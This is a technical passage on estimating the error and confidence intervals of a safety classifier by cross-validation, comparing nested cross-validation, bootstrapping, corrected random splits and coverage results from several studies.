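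For the running example, these are the root mean squared errors under the two learning curves, again treating the held-out errors as independent:

| Folds | Error = 3% + 2/t | Error = 3% + 20/t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.10 points | 5.28 points |
| 5 | 0.94 points | 1.91 points |
| 10 | 0.93 points | 1.50 points |
| 400 (leave-one-out) | 0.92 points | 1.36 points |

With the flatter curve, there is little reason to go beyond five folds. With the steeper one, ten folds are clearly better than five, almost entirely because the bias is lower. A team that trains a logistic regression on stored activations can run leave-one-out quickly and may as well use it. A team that fine-tunes a large model for each fold would probably stop at five or ten.

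### When the fold count does affect the variance

The leading part of the variance is a good guide only if joint effects are small. A joint effect occurs when one prompt's influence depends on which other prompts are present. Joint effects are not small for one-nearest-neighbour regression, which copies each prediction from the closest training example. O'Connell and Speiser prove that in this case they are as large as the leading part, even in large samples.

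Each classifier must also depend only on its own training set. Suppose a developer scales the total penalty on large weights to the full 400 prompts and uses the same penalty in every fold. Smaller training sets then have a heavier penalty per prompt, so the classifiers and their variance change with K. Tuning the penalty separately within each training set avoids this.

The sampling variance can also rise with training set size, though the known examples are contrived. In one, the model predicts the same probability for everyone, halfway between the observed share of positive cases and a fixed guess of 75%. When the true share is between 5/12 and 1/2, the variance of the model's estimated squared error rises with more training data, and K-fold with enough repetitions beats leave-one-out. O'Connell and Speiser consider such cases possible but counterintuitive.

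The exact variance formula applies to a safety classifier's errors of 0 or 1, but the paper's conditions for ignoring joint effects are easier to meet with a smooth loss. Replacing one training prompt changes a smooth loss slightly, whereas it either flips a 0-or-1 error or leaves it unchanged. For a stable probe, I expect the variance of the error rate to be nearly independent of K, but I would treat this as a good approximation rather than a proven result.

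The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one, with ties counting half. It therefore averages over pairs of prompts rather than single prompts. Both scores in a pair should come from the same classifier, so ordinary K-fold compares only prompts in the same fold. The team's 100 harmful and 300 benign prompts form 30,000 pairs. Five folds cover 6,000 of them, ten folds cover 3,000, and leave-one-out covers none.

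More folds therefore bring the AUC closer to that of the deployed classifier but add split noise, especially when one class is rare. An intermediate number can be best. Leave-pair-out holds out one harmful and one benign prompt at a time. It compares every such pair once but would need 30,000 classifiers here. A design that needs fewer classifiers, which O'Connell and Speiser credit to Yousef, divides each class into K folds and holds out every combination of a harmful fold and a benign fold. With K = 5, it needs 25 classifiers and also compares every pair once.

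### What repeating the folds buys

A team can shuffle the prompts, run 5-fold again and average the results. If it does this R times, the variance is exactly

sampling variance + (split noise of one run)/R

Repetition doesn't reduce the sampling variance. It also doesn't turn 5-fold into leave-one-out, since each classifier still trains on 320 prompts.

When joint effects are small, the split noise is a small part of the variance after one run, and O'Connell and Speiser's results suggest using extra computation for more folds rather than repeated runs. For example, if 50 classifiers can be trained, one run with 50 folds of eight prompts should beat ten repetitions of 5-fold. This requires that the sampling variance not rise with training size and that a condition on how pairs of examples interact be met. The second condition can fail for an overconfident model, meaning one whose predicted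 probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.

Eve and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They advise readers to "split repeatedly". They drew many random 80/20 splits and measured the "sample gain", which is how many times larger a single hold-out's test set would have to be to give an equally precise score. In simulated regression problems with 1,000 training examples, the gain after 200 splits was about 5 for ridge regression and an ensemble of randomised trees, 10 for a small neural network, and 15 for a regression on random features. On real data (tissue images and Yelp reviews), it reached about 11 after only 20 splits.

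Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Eve and colleagues compare many splits with one hold-out, which tests on only a fifth of the data. A single run of 5-fold cross-validation tests on all of the data, so it should already have a gain of about 5 over that hold-out. For ridge regression and the tree ensemble, 200 random splits achieved roughly the same gain as one run of 5-fold cross-validation would have.

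Gains above 5 are possible when different classifiers make different mistakes. Eve and colleagues derive an approximation for the gain after J splits:

gain ≈ J/(1 + (J − 1)r)

The redundancy r is the share of the data in each test set multiplied by the correlation between two classifiers' losses on the same test case. If two classifiers always have the same losses, r is 0.2, and the formula gives a gain of 4.2 after 20 splits and 4.9 after 200. The measured gains for ridge regression were 4.1 and 4.8. A gain of 15 after 200 splits corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3. When the correlation is this low, a method's loss on a case depends largely on which training set it got, and averaging over many training sets removes that noise.

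This is compatible with O'Connell and Speiser's theory. A method whose errors change so much from one training set to the next can have large joint effects, as in the nearest-neighbour example, and one run of K-fold then leaves a lot of split noise that repetition can remove. Eve and colleagues also drew new random starting weights or features each time they fitted the neural network and the random-features method. O'Connell and Speiser's variance excludes this noise by holding the random seeds fixed or averaging over them.

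The two papers also measure variance around different targets. Eve and colleagues used a very large extra data set to find each trained classifier's true error, and subtracted it from that classifier's test score. Their gain therefore describes noise around the average error of those particular classifiers, which is close to the third target in the first section. It leaves out the variation in true error between training sets. O'Connell and Speiser include that variation because their target is the average error of the training procedure.

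Suppose that two classifiers' errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. In one run of 5-fold cross-validation, the individual errors then contribute a variance of about 0.87 squared points, and suppose differences between training sets add another 0.87. Unlimited repetition would halve the first part and leave the second unchanged. The test set would seem to have doubled in size by Eve and colleagues' measure, but the standard error for the procedure's average error would fall only from 1.32 to 1.14 points. Ten repetitions would bring it to 1.16.

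I think repeating the split is still worthwhile when training takes little compute, and it can reveal problems that don't show up in a single split. When Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on Yelp reviews, one usually scored higher but occasionally failed to learn, so its average accuracy was slightly lower. With a single split, the two models came out in the correct order of average accuracy in only 24% of runs, compared with 56% with 20 splits. Retraining on one fixed split with new random seeds is a poor substitute because it always tests on the same cases.

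Eve and colleagues suggest estimating the redundancy after three to five splits to decide whether to continue. Across 663 simulated configurations, its rank correlation with the eventual gain was −0.81. But the estimate uses only cases that two test sets share. In the running example, two random test sets of 80 prompts share about 16, which at an error rate of 3.5% would contain about half an error on average. The team would do better to run 5-fold twice, which gives two held-out results for each of the 400 prompts, and check whether the classifiers get the same prompts wrong both times. If they do, a third run would add little.

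## Intervals that can still be computed, and what each assumes

Extra folds and repeated runs make the estimate steadier, but the team still needs an error bar. It can get one despite the 2004 theorem by making assumptions about its training procedure, training more classifiers, or labeling new prompts. The table shows what each method estimates and what it requires for the 400 prompts, assuming five folds for methods that use them.

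| Method | Target | Classifiers to train besides the deployed one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive interval | Average error of the K fold classifiers | 5 |
| Replacing prompts one at a time | Average error of the training procedure | 805 |
| Random splits with a correction (20 splits) | Average error of the training procedure | 20 |
| Bootstrap (1,000 resamples) | Average error of the training procedure | 5,000 |
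| Nested cross-validation (200 repetitions) | Error of the deployed classifier | 3,000 |
| "Honest" estimator (40 extra splits) | Error of a deployed classifier trained on part of the data | 40 |
| Separate test set | Error of the deployed classifier | 0 |

### The naive interval

In the running example, the naive interval runs from 1.7% to 5.3%. Bayle and colleagues prove that, if training is stable, this interval has the right coverage in large samples for the average error of the K classifiers trained during cross-validation. One of their two variance estimates is the naive one. The other averages the variances within the folds, and it also gives a standard error of 0.92 percentage points if the five folds contain 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3 of the 14 errors.

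An interval can ignore both covariances and still be valid, mostly because of the choice of target. The within-fold covariance ω comes from variation in the classifiers' true error rates, which are part of the target, so the estimate and the target move together when those rates change. Some dependence between folds remains because the prompts that test one classifier help to train the others, and stability has to make this dependence negligible.

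Other intervals don't rely on large samples because they use concentration inequalities, which bound the probability of a large deviation at any sample size. Bayle and colleagues computed one for ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), and its narrowest version was 91 times wider than their own widest interval.

### What stability requires

A training procedure is stable if replacing one training example barely changes how the trained model performs on new cases. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, describes stability as a natural condition that reasonable procedures often satisfy. It is attractive for complicated models because it requires no assumptions about the model's form or the data's distribution.

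Bayle and colleagues give two alternative conditions. The first is that when one training prompt is replaced, the share of new prompts whose predicted label flips must shrink faster than 1/n. This is demanding for an error rate, because replacing one prompt typically moves a linear classifier's boundary by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the share of prompts that change sides shrinks only as fast as 1/n. With 400 prompts and five folds, a flip rate of just 7 in 100,000 makes their bound on the neglected variance as large as the variance itself.

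The second condition, which applies when the number of folds stays fixed, is much easier to meet. It requires that classifiers trained on different data sets come to agree as the data sets grow. Let D be the share of new prompts on which two classifiers, trained on separate sets of 320 prompts, give different labels. The choice of training set then contributes D/2 to an error's variance, and the choice of test prompt contributes the rest. These two parts correspond to a decomposition that Lei uses. The total variance in the running example is 0.034, so the training set accounts for about 15% of it if D is 1% and about 44% if D is 3%. Only the 15% figure is reasonably close to what the theorem needs.

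The team can measure disagreement without new labels by training one classifier on each half of its data and comparing their outputs on unlabelled prompts. The result will somewhat overstate D, because each half has only 200 prompts. With ordinary traffic, the team would be measuring disagreement almost entirely on benign prompts, so it would also need some suspicious ones.

### A linear probe and a fine-tuned language model

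A regularised linear probe has a good chance of being stable. The language model is frozen, so the activations don't depend on the 400 labels, and the penalised log-loss has a single minimum. Suppose training minimises the average log-loss plus λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, and no activation vector is longer than B. Replacing one of t training prompts changes the gradient at any point by at most 2B/t. Because the penalty curves the objective by at least λ in every direction, the minimum can move by at most 2B/(λt). The score of a new prompt therefore changes by at most

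2B²/(λt)

With B = 1, λ = 0.1 and t = 320, the bound is 0.0625 on the log-odds scale, so only prompts with scores very close to the threshold can flip. Adding up the possible effects of all 320 prompts bounds the standard deviation of a prompt's score across training sets at 0.79. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. Both bounds are worst cases, and the actual changes should be much smaller.

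These bounds depend heavily on how the team scales the penalty and the activations. If the team keeps the total penalty fixed as the data set grows, instead of the penalty per prompt, λ shrinks in proportion to 1/t and the first bound doesn't shrink at all. If it standardises 3,584 activations to unit variance, B² is about 3,584 instead of 1, and the bound is useless unless λ is very large. A lightly regularised probe with many more weights than prompts may well be unstable. Bates and colleagues simulated a sparse logistic regression with 90 cases and 1,000 features, and the true variance was about 2.65 times the naive estimate. They expect naive intervals to do better with more cases per feature and with stronger regularisation.

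Stability is much harder to defend for a language model fine-tuned on 400 examples. Training changes the features, the objective has many minima, and the result depends on the random seed. Bayle and colleagues cite stability results for stochastic gradient descent that extend to objectives with many minima, but in that case the guarantees require step sizes that shrink quickly, and they would probably not hold after several passes over a small data set. In the experiments by Eve and colleagues, one of two fine-tuned language models occasionally failed to learn at all.

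Suppose one training run in 20 fails and produces a classifier that labels every prompt harmless, which gives it an error rate of 25% on the team's mix of prompts. The chance that at least one of the five fold classifiers fails is 23%, and each failure raises the cross-validated error rate by about 4 points. An interval for the average error of the fold classifiers can still be valid when this happens, because each failure also raises their true average error. But if all five succeed, the team will report a narrow interval around 3.5%, even though the sixth training run, which produces the deployed classifier, still has a 5% chance of failing.

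Comparing two classifiers requires more stability than assessing one. Bayle and colleagues made a neural network and a random forest less stable by weakening the network's regularisation and using deeper trees in the forest. All the tests of which algorithm was better then gave too many false positives, except the one based on a single hold-out. The intervals for individual algorithms remained good. The difference between two algorithms' losses varies much less from case to case than either loss does, so the same instability matters more.

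### Adding the variance from training

A researcher who wants to know the average error of the training procedure needs a wider interval in most cases, because the fold classifiers' average error is itself a matter of luck. Austern and Zhou (2020), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation*, prove a central limit theorem for this target. Under somewhat stronger stability conditions, the cross-validated estimate is approximately normal with variance

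(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρ)/n

The three terms are the test, training and covariance components that O'Connell and Speiser later derived for a wider range of designs. The naive formula estimates only the test term, σ₁². The training term, σ₂², is the training set size times the variance of the true error rate across training sets.

In the running example, σ₁² is about 0.034. Suppose the true error rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across training sets of 320, so σ₂² is 0.008. If ρ is zero, the standard error rises from the naive value of 0.92 points to 1.02. If a prompt's two effects have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 1.21 points. With a correlation of −0.5, it is 0.80 points, which is below the naive value.

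ρ can be positive or negative. Austern and Zhou analyse the error rate of a simple classifier that assigns each case to the class with the nearer mean. With two folds, ρ makes the large-sample variance 22% higher for one distribution of the data and about 15% lower for another. In the first example, the large-sample formula was still inaccurate with 320 cases. The simulated variance was 2.4 times the formula's value, even though the classifier has only one feature. The formula may therefore be unreliable for a team with 400 prompts and thousands of features.

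To estimate the full variance, Austern and Zhou replace prompts one at a time. With 400 prompts the procedure is as follows:

1. Run 5-fold cross-validation on the first 200 prompts.
2. Replace the first of these prompts with one from the unused 200, run cross-validation again on the same folds, and record how much the error rate changes.
3. Put the original prompt back and do the same for each of the other 199, using a different spare each time.
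4. Add up the squared changes and halve the total. This estimates the variance of an error rate based on 200 prompts. Halve it again for 400 prompts.

The first halving is necessary because each change reflects two prompts, the one removed and the one that replaced it. The changes include training effects because four of the five classifiers must be retrained each time. Austern and Zhou call the method computationally intractable for large samples and general models, but it is feasible for a probe, where it means fitting 805 logistic regressions on stored activations. However, the estimate comes from a data set half the size, which Bates and colleagues found can make intervals too wide. For least squares with 200 cases and 20 features, the intervals were about twice as wide as those from nested cross-validation.

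Lei shows that fewer spares can be enough. If stronger stability conditions hold, the number of spares only has to grow without limit as the dataset grows, however slowly. It is unclear how to estimate this variance consistently with no spares. The team could cross-validate on 380 prompts and use 20 as spares, which would require training 85 classifiers. The variance estimate would be very rough for a rare error, because at an error rate of 3.5%, only one or two of the 20 replacements would change the error recorded for the replaced prompt.

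### Correcting random splits

A cheaper method is the correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003 for random train-test splits. The team draws S splits and computes s², the variance of the S test error rates. The corrected variance of their average is

s² × (1/S + test size/training size)

The usual formula multiplies the variance of the error rates across splits by 1/S, where S is the number of splits, and takes the square root. The correction adds the ratio of test to training examples to 1/S. Suppose the team draws 20 random 80/20 splits of 400 examples, and the test error rates have a standard deviation of 1.84 points. The usual standard error is 0.41 points. The correction replaces 1/20 with 1/20 + 80/320, or 0.30, which raises the standard error to 1.01 points. The 95% interval around 3.5% then runs from 1.5% to 5.5%.

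A short calculation shows when the correction is exact. Let V be the variance of one split's error rate and r the correlation between the error rates of two splits. On average s² equals V(1 − r), because it measures only differences between splits. The true variance of the average is

V(1 − r) × (1/S + r/(1 − r))

The correction is therefore exact if r equals the share of the data in each test set, because r/(1 − r) then equals the test size divided by the training size. Here that share is 0.2. Two random test sets of 80 prompts have 16 in common on average, so r would be 0.2 if training always produced the same classifier. The correction is thus exact when performance depends on how many prompts the classifier trains on but not on which ones.

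The corrected interval is too narrow if different training sets shift the error rates of all the splits in the same direction, which raises r, and too wide if different training sets lead classifiers to make different mistakes on the same prompts, which lowers r. Bates and colleagues object that the correction does not measure the covariance that causes the problem. With very many splits, the corrected standard error in this example falls to the naive value of 0.92 points, so the correction makes up for reusing test prompts but not for the effects of training.

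The formula doesn't apply to the folds of a single run. The folds' test sets share no prompts, so under the same condition their error rates would be uncorrelated. Using 1/5 + 1/4 in place of 1/5 would make the standard error 1.5 times as large as it should be.

### Bootstrapping the whole procedure

*Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, by Cai and colleagues, proposes rerunning all of cross-validation on resampled data. The team draws 400 prompts with replacement from its 400, runs cross-validation on the resample, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error for the training procedure's average error. This standard error includes the training effects because the training prompts change along with the test prompts.

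A resample contains some prompts several times, and all copies of a prompt have to go into the same fold so that no classifier is tested on prompts it trained on. Each result also contains split noise, which Cai and colleagues separate out with a random-effects model that divides the variance into variance between resamples and variance within them. If the results have a variance of 1.9 squared points, and repeated runs on the same resample have a variance of 0.4, the remaining 1.5 gives a standard error of 1.22 points. This standard error is suitable for an estimate averaged over many runs. For a single run, the split noise should be included, which gives a standard error of 1.38 points.

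The bootstrap assumes that training on a resample is like training on new data. A resample of 400 contains only about 253 different prompts, so each fold classifier trains on about 202 different prompts instead of 320. A classifier with thousands of weights could behave quite differently when trained on so many duplicates. The method also takes too much compute for most fine-tuned models.

Yousef tried to avoid the refitting by using influence functions, which approximate how the estimate would change if one case had slightly more weight. In the simulations, the ordinary formulas came closer to the true standard error, even though they ignore the covariances. Yousef's explanation is that cross-validation doesn't average each case over enough training sets to make the estimate smooth.

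### Which error cross-validation tracks

The methods so far estimate averages, but an operator usually cares about one classifier. Ideally, the cross-validated error rate would be higher if the team happened to draw a bad set of training prompts. Bates and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen for ordinary least squares. Their proof assumes a correct linear model with normal noise of constant size and uses squared error.

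Adding any linear function of the features to all the outcomes shifts every fold's predictions by the same function, so the held-out errors stay the same. The cross-validated error therefore depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted values, while the true error of the final model depends only on its coefficients. For least squares with normal noise, residuals and coefficients are independent given the features. Cross-validation on new outcomes drawn for the same features would therefore be just as informative about the original model's error as cross-validation on the original data.

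The features could still link the cross-validated error to the final model's true error, since some sets of features allow better estimates than others. Bates and colleagues show that this link is weak when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of cases, n. The variance of the true error due to noise in the outcomes is then of order 1/n, while the part due to the features is of order 1/n², so the correlation between the two errors tends to zero. If the number of features stays fixed, the differences between the targets shrink faster than the standard error, so the choice of target eventually stops mattering.

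In a simulation with 100 cases and 20 features, the correlation was below 1%, while the correlation with the average error of the fold models was 8.5%. Cross-validation still estimated that average less accurately than either of the other two targets, even though the average is the target for which Bayle and colleagues' theorem holds.

The evidence for classifiers is only experimental. In simulated logistic regressions, the correlation between the cross-validated estimate and the final model's error was small but larger than for least squares, and cross-validation estimated the procedure's average error slightly more accurately than the final model's error. In ridge regression, the correlation rose with the strength of the penalty, to about 0.15 in one example. Bates and colleagues suggest that a model that overfits less leaves the held-out data "fresher". A strongly regularised probe may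 behave similarly, but with a correlation of 0.15, the estimate would explain only about 2% of the variance in the deployed classifier's error.

An interval can still be computed for the deployed classifier's error, but it has to be wider. If the standard error for the procedure's average is 1.02 points, and the deployed classifier's true error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points around that average, the combined standard error is about 1.14 points, assuming the two sources of variation are uncorrelated.

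### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues aim their own interval at the deployed classifier. They chose this target because they had found a way to estimate the mean squared error of cross-validation around it, and they knew of no similar way for the procedure's average. With 400 prompts and five folds, one repetition goes like this:

1. Set aside one fold of 80 prompts.
2. Run 4-fold cross-validation on the other 320. Each inner classifier trains on 240 prompts. Record the average error.
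3. Train one classifier on all 320 prompts and test it on the 80 that were set aside. Record its error rate.
4. Compute (a), the squared difference between the two error rates, and (b), the variance of the 80 errors divided by 80.
5. Do the same for the other four folds.

The team then reshuffles the prompts and repeats this, 200 times in the paper's experiments. The average of (a) minus the average of (b) is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error of 4-fold cross-validation on 320 prompts, when it is used to estimate the error of the classifier trained on those 320. The difference in (a) arises because the inner cross-validation estimate differs from the classifier's true error and because the 80 test prompts give only a noisy measurement of that true error. Given the 320 training prompts, the measurement noise averages zero and is independent of the error in the cross-validation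 estimate, so subtracting the noise variance leaves the mean squared error of cross-validation.

Suppose (a) averages 6.2 squared points and (b) averages 4.2, a difference of 2.0. Multiplying by 4/5 adjusts for having 400 prompts instead of 320, and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.26 points. Bates and colleagues also keep the result between the naive standard error and √K times that value, here 0.92 and 2.05 points. For errors of 0 or 1, they build the interval on a transformed scale, the arcsine of the square root of the error rate. The resulting interval is asymmetric, and for an estimated error rate of 3.5% it would run from about 1.5% to 6.4%.

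The inner classifiers train on fewer prompts, so the estimate also needs a bias correction. The method assumes that the error rate falls as a + b/t, where t is the training size, as it does in the first learning curve in the previous section. The team can estimate the drop from 240 to 320 prompts by comparing nested with ordinary cross-validation. On that curve, the drop is about 0.21 points. Under the formula, the drop from 320 to 400 is 3/5 as large, and the team subtracts both drops from the estimate.

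This unbiased estimate doesn't contradict the 2004 theorem. The obstacle there was μ², but the mean squared error around a particular classifier's true error depends instead on the expected square of the true error. This is the probability that one classifier gets two fresh prompts wrong, which can be estimated from the 80 prompts set aside. Nested cross-validation also trains classifiers on smaller subsets, whereas the theorem covers only a single run of cross-validation. The estimate is exactly unbiased only for 320 prompts, so extending it to 400 is an approximation.

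Nested cross-validation assumes almost nothing about the classifier, apart from the normal approximation and the adjustments for sample size. But its estimate can be noisy, because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. Repetition removes the noise from the splits but not the noise from having only 400 prompts with 14 errors. With ten folds and 200 repetitions, Bates and colleagues needed about 1,000 times as many fits as ordinary cross-validation. Those fits took around ten seconds for a small logistic regression, but that many would be prohibitive for a fine-tuned language model.

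### Evaluating the classifier that is actually deployed

*A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single split. The team trains a classifier on 320 prompts, tests it on the other 80, and deploys it without retraining on all 400. The hold-out error rate is then an unbiased but noisy estimate of the deployed classifier's error rate. To reduce the noise, the team repeats the training and testing on about 40 other random splits and moves the first result towards their average, by an amount that depends on how much the classifiers' true error rates seem to differ.

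Suppose the first classifier gets 4 of its 80 test prompts wrong, an error rate of 5% with a standard error of 2.4 points. The average over all the splits is 3.6%, and the true error rates appear to have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Weighting the 5% and the 3.6% by the inverse of their variances gives an estimate of 3.7%. Almost all of the weight goes to the average, because 80 test prompts give little information about how this classifier differs from the others. The weighting formula treats the average as known exactly, so the standard error it gives would be too small. Pan and colleagues take their intervals from a Bayesian version of the model.

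In the paper's experiments, the estimator was usually about as accurate as the better of the hold-out estimate and the cross-validated average. Any further gain was small. With 80 training and 220 test cases from a bike rental data set, its mean error was about 6% lower than that of either alternative. The method also assumes that the classifiers' true error rates are independent draws from a normal distribution. Classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the same 400 prompts don't satisfy this exactly, and a fine-tuned model that occasionally fails to learn would violate it badly.

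A separate test set requires much weaker assumptions. The team trains on all 400 prompts, freezes the classifier and its operating threshold, and runs it on newly labelled prompts. The new errors are independent, so the ordinary formula is valid and the 2004 theorem doesn't apply. This holds however unstable training is, because the target is the error of this one classifier. When there are only a few errors, an exact interval for counts can replace the normal approximation.

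The new prompts must be independent draws from the source the team cares about, and the team must not use them to choose the threshold, the layer or anything else. To match the naive standard errors from cross-validation, the team would need another 400 prompts, 100 of them harmful.

Teams that hold out part of their existing data often retrain on all of it before deployment. Bates and colleagues show that the hold-out standard error is then slightly too small, because it leaves out the difference between the tested classifier and the deployed one, but they don't consider this a major worry in practice. In an 80/20 split of the 400 prompts, with true error rates that vary by 0.5 points between training sets, the correct standard error would be at most about 2.2 points instead of 2.1. If a fine-tuned model sometimes fails to learn, however, the difference could be much larger, and the team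 would do better to deploy the classifier it tested.

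## How often the intervals are right in simulations and benchmarks

To measure coverage, an experimenter draws a data set, computes the interval, and scores the classifier on a very large separate sample to estimate its true error. The experimenter repeats this a few hundred times with new data sets from the same source. The estimated coverage is the share of intervals that contain their classifier's score on the large sample.

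Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues ran the largest test of coverage so far, comparing 13 interval methods on 19 tabular regression and classification problems with seven learning algorithms and eight loss functions. Three of the algorithms took too much computation to run with every method, so they were run only with the methods that had done best. For each combination, they usually drew 500 data sets and estimated the true error from 100,000 further rows. With 500 repetitions, an estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of about one percentage point. At an error rate of 3.5%, the estimate of the true error from 100,000 rows has a standard error of about 0.06 points, far less than the naive standard error of 0.92 points in the running example.

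The benchmark results partly support the naive interval. Bayle and colleagues proposed it for the average error of the fold classifiers and tested it on two data sets. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues report that it also performed very well in their experiments. They also found that K-fold intervals tend to be too high, as expected from the smaller training sets.

Reimplementing the methods revealed an error in Austern and Zhou's published formula, which estimates the standard error by replacing prompts one at a time. Its result is too large by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The four-step version in the previous section already includes the correction. The error explains part of the excess width that Bates and colleagues observed. Intervals twice as wide as those from nested cross-validation would still be about 1.4 times as wide after the correction.

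The other discrepancy is that the published software for nested cross-validation uses a larger bias correction than the published formula. With five folds, the formula multiplies the measured drop in error by 1.6 and the software by about 2.0. On the flatter learning curve from the earlier sections, the team would subtract 0.42 points using the software, instead of 0.33 using the formula.

### How much variance the naive formula misses

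Alongside their 2004 proof, Bengio and Grandvalet reported experiments that split the variance into its three parts. On the Letter data, a public data set for recognising printed capital letters, the σ² part made up only 50 to 70% of the total. The naive formula captures little more than that part, so the true standard error was about 1.2 to 1.4 times the naive one. If the estimates are normal and unbiased, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value between 83% and 90% of the time.

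The problem was worse in simulated data with outliers, where the between-fold covariance γ was about as important as σ². This is probably because an outlier distorts the classifier for every fold except the one that holds it out, so those classifiers' errors rise together. A badly mislabelled prompt could affect a probe in the same way.

O'Connell and Speiser found a similar gap in a simulation with only two input features. They fitted a smoother, which predicts each outcome from a weighted average of nearby training cases, and scored it by the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. The terms from refitting the model made up 45% of the first-order variance, so an interval that leaves them out would cover about 85% of the time instead of 95%.

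The 45% figure comes from one smoother with one loss, in a set-up that tends to make the refitting terms large. The smoother averages over a fixed distance however much data it has, so it never converges to the best possible predictions. It also doesn't minimise the Brier score, so the refitting terms don't vanish, as they would for logistic regression scored by log-loss.

The simulation also tested the variance formula on three metrics, with several splitting schemes and sample sizes from 250 to 1,000. When the formula included the joint effects of pairs of cases, the variance over 100,000 simulated data sets was within 6% of the prediction. With only the first-order terms, which omit those effects, the prediction was off by up to 23%. If the true variance is 23% higher than predicted, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 92% of the time. So even an interval that includes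 all the first-order terms can have slightly less than 95% coverage at the sample sizes that safety teams have.

### Few cases and many features

Bates and colleagues measured coverage directly, in conditions chosen to be hard. Their main example is the sparse logistic regression from the previous section, which sets most weights to zero. The data have 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of which carry any signal. The naive 90% interval missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and it would have to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 90% coverage. Its narrow width explains the whole failure, because a normally distributed estimate with 2.65 times the naive variance would also miss 31% of the time.

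They then compared the naive interval with nested cross-validation and with a single 80/20 hold-out followed by retraining on all the data. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals missed the final classifier's error. A correct interval should miss 10% of the time.

| Data | Cases | Features | Naive | Nested | Hold-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, best possible error 33% | 100 | 20 | 18% | 8% | 13% |
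| Simulated, best possible error 23% | 100 | 20 | 14% | 5% | 20% |
| Simulated, sparse signal | 90 | 1,000 | 28% | 13% | 16% |
| Simulated, sparse signal | 200 | 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 13% |
| Simulated, sparse signal, correlated features | 90 | 1,000 | 30% | 13% | 19% |
| Radar images of corn and oats | 50 | 174 | 14% | 8% | 35% |
| Radar images of corn and oats | 100 | 174 | 12% | 9% | 19% |

The miss rate for nested cross-validation was closer to 10% than the naive interval's in nearly every row, although it was still 13% in the two hardest settings. Its intervals were 1.2 to 1.8 times as wide as the naive ones. For the 400 prompts, those factors would raise the standard error from 0.92 points to between 1.1 and 1.7.

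An interval that lies entirely below the true error makes a safety classifier look safer than it is. A correct 90% interval does this 5% of the time. With 90 cases and 1,000 independent features, the naive interval was too low 12% of the time and the nested interval 7%. With 200 cases, the figures were 7% and 5%. In the simulated classification problems, more of the naive interval's misses were entirely above the true error, partly because cross-validation tends to overestimate error.

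The hold-out did worst where errors were rare. On the crop data with 50 cases, only ten were left for testing, and the classifier's true error was about 11%. The chance of seeing no errors in ten cases is then roughly a third, and the interval computed from zero errors ends at about 7%. That almost exactly accounts for the 31% of runs in which the hold-out interval was too low. The interval for the team's miss rate could be too low for the same reason. If the true miss rate is 8% and the hold-out contains 20 harmful prompts, the filter will catch all 20 about 19% of the time, and a 95% interval computed the same way would end at 4.7%, below the true rate.

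The naive interval improves as the number of cases per feature grows. In linear regression with 20 features, it had poor coverage until there were about 400 cases. With ten cases per feature, it still missed about 15% of the time instead of the intended 10%. This helps explain why it performed well in the benchmark by Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, which covered a much wider range of problems.

### Why intervals covered only 55% on tabular data

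*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports far worse coverage in a study of 2,047 public tabular data sets with two classes. Nominal 95% intervals from 5-fold cross-validation, computed for the AUC rather than an error rate, contained the supposed true value only 55% of the time. That figure is an average over logistic regression, random forests and decision trees on the 1,833 data sets where all three ran successfully.

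Roth attributes the shortfall to the correlation between folds and cites the 2004 theorem. But two other causes account for about half of it.

These intervals are too narrow partly because they multiply the fold-spread standard error by 1.96 as if it were known exactly, when it is estimated from only five numbers. Even if the five fold scores were independent and normally distributed, such an interval would contain the true value only 88% of the time. The correct multiplier is 2.78, from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and using it raised the measured coverage from 55% to 70%.

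The other issue is the value used as the truth. Roth set aside half of each data set, cross-validated on the remaining half, and treated the AUC on the first half as the truth. Because the halves are the same size, this reference value is about as noisy as the cross-validated estimate. Intervals designed to contain a fixed value will often miss it because of that added noise.

| | Multiplier 1.96 | Multiplier 2.78 |
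| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent folds, exact truth | 88% | 95% |
| Independent folds, truth as noisy as the estimate | 76% | 88% |
| Measured by Roth | 55% | 70% |

Correlation between folds can therefore explain at most the drop in coverage from 76% to 55%, or from 88% to 70%. Both drops imply that the gap between estimate and truth was typically 2.3 times the fold-spread standard error, whereas noise in the measured truth alone would make it 1.4 times.

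Correlation probably doesn't explain even all of that. Decision trees change much more than logistic regression from one training set to the next, yet their coverage was almost identical, at 54.5% and 56.3% respectively. Coverage also stayed at 56 or 57% across data sets ranging from fewer than 200 rows to more than 5,000. Logistic regression on thousands of rows and a few dozen features should be very stable. Something else probably contributes, such as related rows within a data set or AUC values so close to 1 that the fold scores are far from normally distributed.

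Roth also compared six ways of building the interval, this time with three repetitions of 5-fold cross-validation. The best method used the standard deviation of the fold scores without dividing it by √5, which makes the interval 2.2 times as wide as it would be with the division. Its intervals contained the true value about 87% of the time. Roth calls this method Conservative-Z, but Nadeau and Bengio had already used that name for a different method, which runs random splits separately within two halves of the data.

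Using the undivided standard deviation is a crude way to guard against intervals that are too narrow, and the resulting width depends heavily on how the errors happen to fall across the folds. If the running example's 14 errors fall into the folds as 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3, the interval runs from 1.4% to 5.6%. If they fall as 1, 4, 2, 5 and 2, it runs from zero to 7.5%.

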